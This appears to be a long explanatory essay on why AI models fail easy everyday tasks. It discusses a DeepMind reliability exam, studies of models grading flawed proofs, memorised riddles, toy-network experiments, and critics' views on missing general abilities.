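This produced 321 seed questions. The finished exam has 136 families, each with one seed and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The main score measures the floor. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 right answers. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news summary, also refers to 16 right answers in a row. Each model in fact answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues based their score on an earlier measure, which gives the chance that four answers drawn at random from the full set are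 all right. For a question with *c* right answers out of six, that chance is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. It is 1 if all six answers are right, one-third if five are, and one-fifteenth if four are. If the exam uses the same formula, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 costs the model two-thirds of its credit for that family.

### Results for eighteen models

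The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family. When they had to be right every time, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside the top five, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

The ceilings are weak evidence of ability, because one success is easy to get. Even the weakest model's ceiling was above 98%. Some answers are small numbers, and a model whose count varies between three, four and five mugs will sometimes give the correct answer, four. A ceiling of 100% therefore fits, but doesn't prove, the uneven-profile view that models have the ability but don't always use it.

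The order of the leading models is also uncertain. With only 136 families, Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly four or five points. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, notes that scores depend on how much computing a model uses for each answer, so the rankings may change as companies adjust that setting.

### Scattered or concentrated mistakes

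Suppose a model is right 97% of the time, which is about the average for the top five, and that every mistake is an independent accident. The chance of getting four answers right in a row is then

0.97⁴ = 0.885,

and the chance of getting 16 right in a row is

0.97¹⁶ = 0.614.

Kelly and colleagues' "family pass⁴" score requires 16 right answers per family. If mistakes were random, the models would score about 61%. They scored 85.8%, so their mistakes are concentrated in relatively few families. Despite the score's name, 88.5% is the wrong comparison, because it is the expected rate for only four right answers. Astra, which is right 97.8% of the time on a single try, would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of families if its mistakes were random, but it did so in 92.4%.

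The same 3% of wrong answers can produce very different floors, depending on where they fall.

| Where the wrong 3% of answers fall | Families with every answer right |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| On a few questions that the model always gets wrong, each in a different family | 88% |
| In a few families that the model always gets wrong | 97% |
| Observed average for the top five | 85.8% |

The observed figure is closest to the second row, but other patterns could also produce it, such as questions that a model gets wrong half the time. The third row can't fully explain the figure, because the top five models succeeded at least once in every family. In the families where these models made mistakes, they got roughly 3.4 of the 16 answers wrong on average. If their mistakes were random, that average would be about 1.2.

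A common remedy for these mistakes is to ask three times and take the majority answer. If a model makes random mistakes 3% of the time, this reduces the error rate to about 0.3%. But if it gets a particular question wrong 80% of the time, the majority answer is wrong about 90% of the time, so asking again makes things worse.

How mistakes add up over a long job also depends on whether they are concentrated. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks because small errors compound. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a job without a mistake falls below half at 23 steps. A model whose mistakes are concentrated could go much longer without one if the job avoids the skills it is weak at, but it would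 go wrong almost at once if every step required one of them.

### Pictures, and how people did

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. The share of perception mistakes is this high partly because 58% of the exam's questions have pictures. But even if all the remaining mistakes were on text-only questions, the error rate would still be about twice as high on questions with pictures.

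Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Zhang and colleagues found the same in their tests with tangled ropes, and the trouble models have had with clocks fits this pattern. Moravec would have expected models to be weak at perception, but not that they would still be weak at it with so much computing power.

The exam is less informative about commonsense problems like the car wash question. Only four of its 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning, and three test simple arithmetic.

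Human raters' answers to the seed questions give a rough idea of how hard the questions are for people. For every seed in the final exam, at least three of four raters answered correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, as Faisal reports. If all four answered each seed, these figures imply that about 37% of the seeds had one wrong answer. Many of these questions are therefore easy for people but not trivial.

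The best models were therefore more accurate than people on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had favoured people by keeping seed questions that people usually got right and at least one model had got wrong. The two averages cover slightly different questions, since the models' scores include the variants, but the result is still a reason not to treat the exam as proof that people are more reliable.

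The raters' average can't be compared with the models' family scores either. A person who was right 90.8% of the time and made mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, partly because they would remember answers they had already worked out when a question was repeated, whereas the models had no memory of earlier attempts.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

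Every seed was a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the exam can't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in ordinary use. The selection process removed questions that every model on the panel got right, which would include most everyday questions.

The filter is less severe than it sounds, because one wrong answer in 20 was enough for a question to enter the exam. If all five models got a question right 99% of the time, there was still an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer. At 97%, the chance was 46%. Some questions will therefore have entered the exam by chance and will look easier on a second test. The panel also included a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a question that only it failed might be easy for a leading model. These effects raise the scores, while the removal of questions that no model failed lowers them.

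Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws on software engineering to separate testing that looks for faults from testing that assesses reliability. To find faults, testers should concentrate on likely weak spots, as Kelly and colleagues did, but to assess reliability they need a sample of what the system's users actually do. Testing on such a sample may find fewer new faults, but it gives stronger evidence about reliability in the intended use.

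Zhao argues that the answer will differ from one user to another. Suppose a model gets 1% of text questions wrong and 10% of questions that involve counting things in pictures. For an editor, 95% of whose questions are about text, the error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

For a warehouse clerk who spends 90% of the time having the model count boxes in photographs, it is

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%.

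Both use the same model, and a single reliability score would mislead at least one of them.

The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no web search and no way to run code, because they wanted to measure the model and not its harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A commercial product might do better on letter-counting questions by writing a short program. It could also do worse, since a long conversation gives it more chances to make mistakes than a single short question does.

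Future versions will also be selected for questions that models fail. Google is running a public competition until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong, and expects to use winning entries in later versions. Scores on the next version may therefore be lower only because contestants found harder questions. Repeated tests on the current set are a better way to track progress, because Google keeps 432 of its 544 questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

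### A human baseline that models passed

SimpleBench, an earlier test of everyday reasoning, shows how quickly a gap between people and models can close on a fixed set of questions. Its more than 200 multiple-choice text questions cover space and time, social situations and trick wording, and require no more than high-school knowledge. It was designed as a test on which ordinary people would beat the best models, at a time when models already outperformed non-specialists on most other text benchmarks.

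Nine people took the test and averaged 83.7%. For a while in 2026, the best model was Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. On the test's website, the creators have since crossed out the claim that people outperform every model tested, and the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle.

Nine people are too few to show exactly when models caught up. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 91%. Claude Fable, at 81.9%, may already have matched people, or models may still have had several points to gain.

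A model that matches the human average of about 84% on SimpleBench still gets about one easy question in six wrong. SimpleBench also averages each model's results over five runs, so a model can exceed the human baseline while changing its answers from one run to the next. Models have exceeded that baseline without having to show the consistency that Humanity's First Exam requires.

### Better at solving than at checking

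Earlier language models were weak at counting and following simple rules, even when they could do much harder things. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ability inversion". It cites 2024 studies in which models were unreliable at counting and at simple changes to strings of symbols, or did worse when researchers altered the usual rules of a task. The best models of late 2026 probably make few such mistakes on short text questions, judging by their results on Humanity's First Exam.

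Fang and colleagues also warn that a wrong answer rarely shows which ability failed. A model may fail a reasoning problem because it reasoned poorly, lost track of some information, or couldn't combine the two skills. Kelly and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing one ability at a time, but that is hard to do. For example, they classify the neon sign question as colour identification, although the model must also read the words, find the third letter of each and keep the colours in order.

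A newer example of inversion is checking an argument, which people usually find easier than constructing one. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether this is also true of reasoning models. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but left the final answer intact. They removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, deleted a fact from the problem that the solution relied on, or replaced the argument with one that assumed its own conclusion. A model that only solves the problem and compares answers will miss all of these flaws.

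After seeing instructions and six graded examples, the models graded each solution from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. Sun and colleagues also had the models solve the original problems and grade ordinary solutions, in which the reasoning and the answer were either both right or both wrong.

| Task | Nine models | 195 people |
|---|---|---|
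| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grading good reasoning with a right answer | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grading bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grading bad reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had the lowest score in the last row. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 83.4%. Newer models are much better at grading the damaged solutions, but even the best was at least 11 percentage points worse at this than at solving the problems. For people, the difference was about 6 points.

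One damaged solution concerned a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It reached the right answer, 20 trucks, by citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation that it didn't contain and treating the invented principle as a matter of style. The solution does mention that 20 and twice 20 make 60, though, and a lenient teacher might have accepted that as a check.

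Sun and colleagues found that models often solved the problem themselves, confirmed that their answer matched the one given, and then overlooked the flaw in the reasoning or produced a justification for it. In four models whose internal activity they could alter, they replaced the activity produced by a right final answer with the activity produced by a wrong one, and the models' verdicts changed in a substantial share of cases. This is good evidence that a right answer makes these models more likely to accept bad reasoning, although none of the four was a leading commercial model.

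The comparison with people is less clear. People graded solutions to school-level word problems, while the models also graded solutions to harder competition problems, and did so less accurately. Part of the difference between the two gaps may come from the questions. People were also close to chance at noticing a missing step, the flaw the models had the most trouble with. Written mathematics normally skips some steps, so some omissions may not be easy to catch.

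People in this study were slightly less accurate at checking damaged solutions than at solving problems, but checking took them less time. The models wrote more when checking the damaged solutions than when solving the problems, and still did worse. Even models trained specifically to score reasoning step by step made similar mistakes.

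## How can training produce an uneven profile?

The leading models' mistakes on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in particular families of questions, so they need more explanation than random slips would. Most proposed causes involve the material a model is trained on, how that material is presented to it, and what its developers reward. Each cause implies a different remedy.

### What people write down

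Training text contains a great deal of expert work but little of what everyone takes for granted, because people rarely write down the obvious, as in the car wash example.

GPT-4 did better on some tasks that are common in text than on equally complicated tasks that are rare. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked it to decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". When given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply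 by 7/5 and add 31.

Models that reason at length depend less, but still somewhat, on how common a task is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the rarer task. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words beginning with *i*, o1 was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

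These experiments show that frequency matters, but not that common sense is missing from the text. Scarce data may have more effect on how readily a model uses a fact than on whether it has learned it. That would fit the follow-up by Wu and colleagues described in the first section.

Developers try to fill the gaps by writing down more of what is missing. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes Beren Millidge's observation that billions of dollars go to doctors, PhDs and other experts, who write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when specialists' knowledge went into programs as hand-written rules. The method suits medicine, where specialists can state what they know, better than common sense, because nobody can list everything that people leave unsaid.

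### What a program can check

Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) offers a second explanation. Programmers write traditional software for tasks whose steps they can specify, whereas AI training automates tasks whose results a program can verify, because a model can practise them. The model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. Mathematics and programming allow this, but in creative and strategic work the model mostly depends on imitation or on abilities that carry over from other tasks. Narayanan makes much the same point about feedback.

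Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes how verifiable rewards, which a program can compute automatically, became a major part of training that year. The older stages after pretraining were short, but developers could train against verifiable rewards for much longer because these are harder to cheat. They did so with computing power they had meant for pretraining. Abilities therefore "spike" near mathematics and code, where programs can check answers. Benchmarks can be misleading because they are also scored automatically, and developers can build training tasks that closely resemble them.

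If Karpathy is right, training on mathematics should help most with mathematics and similar work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far the gains spread. They used the same method to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, and changed only the prompts and the reward. For some copies, a program checked the final answer, while for others, a reward model (a second AI model trained on human preferences) scored the whole response.

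| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved programming by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no code. It improved conversation only about half as much as training on chat did. This supports Karpathy's claim that open-ended abilities lag when rewards are confined to checkable work. The last row is harder to reconcile with his claim, because a model trained only on conversation, with no reference answers, became almost as good at mathematics as one trained on mathematics.

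The experiment used small models and short training runs. Leading developers train for far longer, so the differences may be larger in their models. On AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, the model trained with checked answers did score higher than the one trained on chat (14.3% versus 11.7%). The conversation scores also come from an AI judge, which may favor some of the same qualities in a response as the reward model.

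Verifiability explains the best-known easy failures less well. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, applies the argument to the car wash question, but a program could check the answer to that question. A program can also draw a clock at a known time and check the model's reading. Developers could have trained models on both tasks if they had thought it worthwhile. The uneven profile in these cases reflects developers' choices about what to reward more than technical limits on what they could reward, and the failures should be easy to fix once someone decides to do so.

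The results from Yin and colleagues suggest adding open-ended prompts and a reward model when training for work that has no automatic check. Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts raised the conversation score by almost 20 points and left the mathematics score nearly unchanged. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes training models to reason without an outside checker or judge.

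### What reaches the model

Some mistakes may come from how a model receives a question. A language model receives each token as a number, not as a string of letters. The word "strawberry" might become three tokens, for "str", "aw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn the spelling of each token from other text, such as word games and lists of rhymes. A person sees the letters, so counting them is easy.

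If a model miscounts letters only because its input hides the individual letters, it should count correctly when it receives them separately or writes a short program to count them. Either remedy would work for any word, so developers wouldn't need to train the model on each one.

Counting errors also have causes other than splitting. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. This may be because the number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

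The order of the input can also matter. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) attributes part of models' sensitivity to order to their design: when a model processes a token, it cannot use later tokens. If a question follows a long document, the question cannot affect how the model processes the document. This makes some order effects possible whatever the training data contain.

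Pictures may lose detail in a similar way when models turn them into tokens. If the conversion blurs the difference between two clock hands, later reasoning cannot recover it. This could explain the finding that extra reasoning helps less with pictures than with text, but so could a shortage of training pictures that require close attention.

### The pull of familiar text

Pretraining teaches a model which text is likely, and this can make it less accurate when the right answer is unlikely text, even on tasks with only one right answer. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. Each task requires the same procedure whether the answer is likely or not, so likelihood should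 not have affected accuracy.

A rough calculation shows how a familiar wrong answer can become more likely than the right one. Suppose the evidence in the question favours the right answer by 20 to 1, but the wrong answer is 50 times as common in text. The combined odds of the right answer are then 20 to 50, a probability of about 29%. If careful reasoning strengthens the evidence to 200 to 1, the odds become 200 to 50 and the probability rises to 80%. In this model, reasoning should reduce the influence of familiar text but not remove it.

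That is roughly what happened with o1. McCoy and colleagues found that it did better than earlier models on many of these tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. They suggest that a model could avoid the problem by using ordinary code for such steps, since code isn't affected by how common an answer is.

Altered riddles are a more everyday example. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

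Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people showed the reverse pattern, solving 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The overall averages don't show this difference because they are close, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models treated the question as if it contained a trick when it didn't.

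To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to recite the rest word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the models were partly recalling answers.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The researchers excluded only eight of 600 human answers because the person already knew the riddle, which means that few people had a remembered answer to mislead them. Looking for a trick in a question that has the form of a riddle is also reasonable, since nearly all such questions have one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether this question needed a trick.

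All nine models also had extended reasoning switched off. Evidence from reasoning models is older and mixed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variations of them. The best models were close to perfect on the originals but much worse on the variations. Prompting for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

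Longer reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly concluded that there would never be any more rabbits. A reasoning model considered that answer but dismissed it as trivial. It then decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and gave the usual Fibonacci numbers.

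### A task with two known layers

Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task needs or whether a large model carries them out. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem by training small networks on a two-layer task he invented. The task had exact rules, so he could compare what a network had learned with the right answer for every possible input.

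The network receives a series of boards. Each board has four records, and each record puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot.

The upper layer is to predict what kind of board comes next, which depends on slot 1 and a hidden switch. A board is "low" if slot 1 holds a total of 1 or less, "high" if it holds 2 or more, and "neutral" in between. A low board turns the switch off, a high board turns it on, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The switch then sets the chances for the next board.

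| | Next board low | Next board neutral | Next board high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Switch on | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network receives only the records and has to output the three probabilities. Training rewards it for predicting the next board, not for adding up the slots. To predict well, it must compute which category slot 1 falls into and store the switch's setting through any run of neutral boards.

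Tsiokos tested what the networks had learned about the slots using probes, which are simple programs that try to read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. Before training, probes could read the slot 1 total on 26–37% of boards. After training, they could read it on 97–98%. For the four slots that didn't matter, probe accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a version of the task where any slot could matter, all five totals became easy to read. Training seems to have organised the networks' internal activity around what the reward required.

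Their average error was tiny, less than a fortieth of that of a method that knows the current board but ignores earlier ones. But on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, the predictions were badly wrong. One measure of the error is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. For the two rows of the table, this is

½ × (¼ + 0 + ¼) = 0.25.

The networks' worst errors were between 0.250 and 0.256, about as bad as having the switch in the wrong position.

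Tsiokos then tested three later networks on all 24,435 possible boards. They got the category wrong on 58, 328 and 87 boards. More than 90% of these errors involved slot 1 totals within one-twelfth of a cutoff, although such boards make up under 4% of all boards. The networks were therefore weakest where a small mistake in the lower layer changes the answer in the upper one.

That explains only some of the upper layer's failures. Tsiokos examined 162 selected sequences from nine networks and found 42 with errors above his limit. In 20 of them, the network had also misread the current board, though this doesn't prove that one error caused the other. Another three seemed to come from a failure to carry information from one board to the next, and the other 19 remain unexplained.

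Further experiments show that learning the lower layer isn't enough. Each row below gives the number of boards misread by three networks.

| How the network gets the slot totals | Boards misread |
|---|---|
| It learns to output them, but the prediction doesn't use that output | 331, 725, 637 |
| It learns to output them, and the prediction uses that output | 117, 43, 39 |
| It receives exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |
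| It receives exact totals as fractions | 317, 121, 10 |

Connecting the learned totals to the prediction removed most of the errors. The last two rows compare the same exact information in two formats, and format alone made the difference between almost no errors and hundreds in one network. This is cleaner evidence that input format matters than anything available from large models, though it involves numbers rather than text.

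Training on the upper layer could also damage the lower one. Tsiokos took three networks that added up the weights correctly in all 1,555 test cases and gave each a single update aimed only at better prediction. After the update, the networks were right in 393, 5 and 518 cases. Much smaller updates did less damage, and blocking the prediction training from changing the lower layer prevented the damage entirely.

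Showing the networks more boards near the cutoffs did not consistently reduce the misreadings. Giving them the exact probabilities to learn from, instead of one randomly drawn next board, cut the misreadings from 58 to 2 in one network and from 328 to 1 in another, but raised them from 87 to 149 in the third. The effects of connection and format appeared in networks with identical training data, so gaps in the data, which are the cause in Gans's theory, can't be the whole explanation.

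Tsiokos limits his claims. He trained only three networks for each condition, each with about 40,000 adjustable numbers, on one family of tasks. The constructed sequences show that failures exist but not how often they would occur in ordinary use. A total that becomes harder to read may still be present in some form, and the experiments don't identify how prediction training damages the sums. He leaves it as "a test to run" whether large models learn the lower layers of their tasks in the same patchy way.

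### Training as a fixed budget

Developers can't train a model on everything for unlimited time. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) builds a mathematical theory around this limit, treating training as a fixed budget of updates that different abilities share. Each update changes the model's internal numbers in the direction that most reduces its training error, and abilities that depend on those changes improve quickly. An ability that hardly affects the training error gets little of the budget.

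In their notation, *g* is the direction and size of an update and *cᵢ* is the direction that would most improve ability *i*. The share of the update that goes to that ability is

*Eᵢ* = |*cᵢ* · *g*| / Σⱼ |*cⱼ* · *g*|,

where the dot product *cᵢ* · *g* measures how far the two directions agree. The shares always add up to 1. Shu and Wei prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if the shares stay uneven for long enough, the gains in ability must be uneven too. They measure this unevenness by the variance of the gains, so unlike the index in the fourth section it involves no comparison with people.

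Improving one ability can help another if both depend on similar internal changes. Shu and Wei describe this with a coupling coefficient, *κ*, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the changes that improve one ability also improve the other, zero when the two abilities need unrelated changes, and negative when they need conflicting ones.

Suppose that moving a model one unit in the best direction for an ability improves that ability by 1. If training moves the model 90 units in the best direction for mathematics and 10 in the best direction for common sense, mathematics gains 90 + 10*κ* and common sense gains 10 + 90*κ*.

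| Coupling, *κ* | Gain in mathematics | Gain in common sense | Variance of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 55 | 400 |
| −0.2 | 88 | −8 | 2,304 |

With positive coupling, most of the benefit to common sense comes from practising mathematics. With negative coupling, practising mathematics makes common sense worse.

The example also shows a weakness in the idea of a fixed budget. When *κ* rises from 0 to 0.5, the share going to mathematics falls from 90% to 63%, yet mathematics gains more. The shares add up to 1 by definition, so a smaller share needn't mean a smaller gain. The theorem shows only that giving one ability more of the budget lowers the minimum gain guaranteed for the others, and whether their actual gains fall depends on the coupling.

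Shu and Wei did not test the theory on real models, but they list five predictions. An uneven split of updates early in training should predict a later uneven profile better than model size does. Making a model larger without broadening its objective should leave some unevenness, while adding explicit training goals for neglected abilities should revive them. Penalising an uneven split should flatten the profile but somewhat weaken the strongest abilities. Balancing abilities should involve a smaller trade-off when the coupling between them is positive.

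In experiments by Yin and colleagues on small models, the couplings were mostly positive. Mathematics training greatly improved programming, and adding chat improved conversation with almost no loss in mathematics. The damage that prediction training did to Tsiokos's networks looks more like a negative coupling, although he says his results don't establish that the two goals interfered with each other.

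### Which failures can developers repair?

Hidden letters are the easiest problem to fix, because one letter-counting tool works for every word. Developers can also fix the gaps left by verifiable rewards, at least one kind of task at a time, if they can find a way to score the work. The transfer between mathematics, code and conversation suggests that they won't have to do this separately for every task.

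Uneven data could keep producing failures for much longer. Developers can pay experts to fill the gaps they know about, but everyday life involves countless facts that nobody thinks to record. Whether each missing fact causes a new failure depends on how well models apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. Some critics think models generalise poorly, in which case developers would never finish filling the gaps one by one.

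Models' tendency to follow familiar text raises the same worry, since anyone can change a few words of any well-known problem. Fascendini and colleagues suggest training models on altered riddles, but they haven't tested whether this would work or help with anything except riddles. It could also make models too ready to take real riddles literally. Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes too cautious in a similar way on the paired questions in the first section.

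Song and colleagues conclude that after developers reduce a bias in a model's reasoning in one context, it often returns in another. For example, GPT-3 failed most of the standard tests of reasoning about what other people believe. Newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of them, but small changes to the questions still cause mistakes. They call some failures "fundamental", meaning that they come from the design of language models and affect many tasks. But most models have similar designs and similar training, so a failure they share could come from either. Much of the evidence also comes from older models.

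Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce models' bias toward familiar text without first finding every altered puzzle. Training o1 to reason improved its results on rare versions of several unrelated tasks at once. Models released around the same time also differ greatly in how strongly they show this bias. Even with extended reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 91% of the combined set of real and altered riddles, and it interpreted most of the altered ones literally. Each of the other eight models treated more than a third of the altered riddles as trick questions.

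## Is one general ability missing?

Several well-known researchers argue that models fail at easy tasks because they lack one general ability, though they disagree about which one. The most direct test of the idea has been ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The best score on the third version rose from under 1% in March 2026 to almost 100% in September.

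### What the critics think is missing

Chollet's candidate is efficient learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice or enough built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how much new skill a system gets out of what it starts with. Much simplified, his formula is

intelligence = difficulty of the new tasks mastered / (built-in knowledge + experience).

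A program that needs millions of games to reach master level at chess is highly skilled, but on Chollet's measure it is less intelligent than a person who gets there after a few thousand. A system that learned unfamiliar tasks from as little experience as people need would be evidence against Chollet's claim.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the newest puzzles, calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. It argues that models reason well only in subjects where they already know a lot and where training could check their answers exactly, so their strengths just reflect what developers trained them on. The paper also claims that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a subject in this way. That claim goes too far, since a doctor reasons much better about symptoms than about engine noises.

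Ilya Sutskever, one of the creators of the 2012 image network and later OpenAI's chief scientist, has a similar complaint. In a November 2025 interview he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. A second student in his example practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He granted that evolution may have prepared people to see and move. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, which evolution can't have prepared them for, so he concluded that people are simply better learners. A model that mastered an unfamiliar field with about as much practice as a talented person needs would be evidence against this view.

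The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had suggested a different missing ability, learning on the job, that June in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He found models passable at tasks such as editing transcripts, but they didn't improve with feedback as an employee would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, and thought nobody would learn to play that way. An AI that started a job as a novice and was much better at it six months later, without its developer retraining it, would be evidence of this ability. Patel now expects general AI sooner than he did then.

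Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the missing piece is a model of the physical world, one that lets a system predict what its actions will do before it acts. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed that systems learn this largely from video. They would predict a summary of what comes next and ignore details that no one could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. He supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

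16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Most of those bytes repeat the moment before, although LeCun replies that repetition is what makes the data possible to learn from. A harder fact for him is that people blind from birth acquire common sense too.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems at a new company. The best evidence against him would be a system built like a language model that could handle ordinary objects in any home. The household robots in the second section provide some of that evidence. They failed without broad training on robot data, which supports LeCun's view that text isn't enough. But with that training, a robot controlled by a model derived from language models washed a greasy pan, which suggests that the language-model design was less of an obstacle than he thought.

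Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't reliably learn abstract rules. In one demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones as examples, which end in 0. When given 1111, it answered 1110. A person would have inferred the rule "copy the input", but the network had learned that the last digit is always 0.

Melanie Mitchell makes the related point that a model can get the right answer without finding the intended rule. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), she and her colleagues had models solve simple ARC-style puzzles and state the rules they had used. When the puzzles came as text, the best models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's did. A model would answer both her objection and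 Marcus's if its stated rules were as sound as people's and still worked when a puzzle changed.

These are different hypotheses, and a result can refute one without affecting the others. Chollet's and Sutskever's are similar, since both concern how much experience a system needs to learn. Patel's concerns whether the learning lasts, and LeCun's concerns what the system learns about.

### Grids of coloured squares

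Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark released in 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions don't help, and a handful of examples gives a statistical method little data to learn from.

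People find these puzzles easy because the rules use only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire very early and without lessons. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, and that one shape can be inside another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle.

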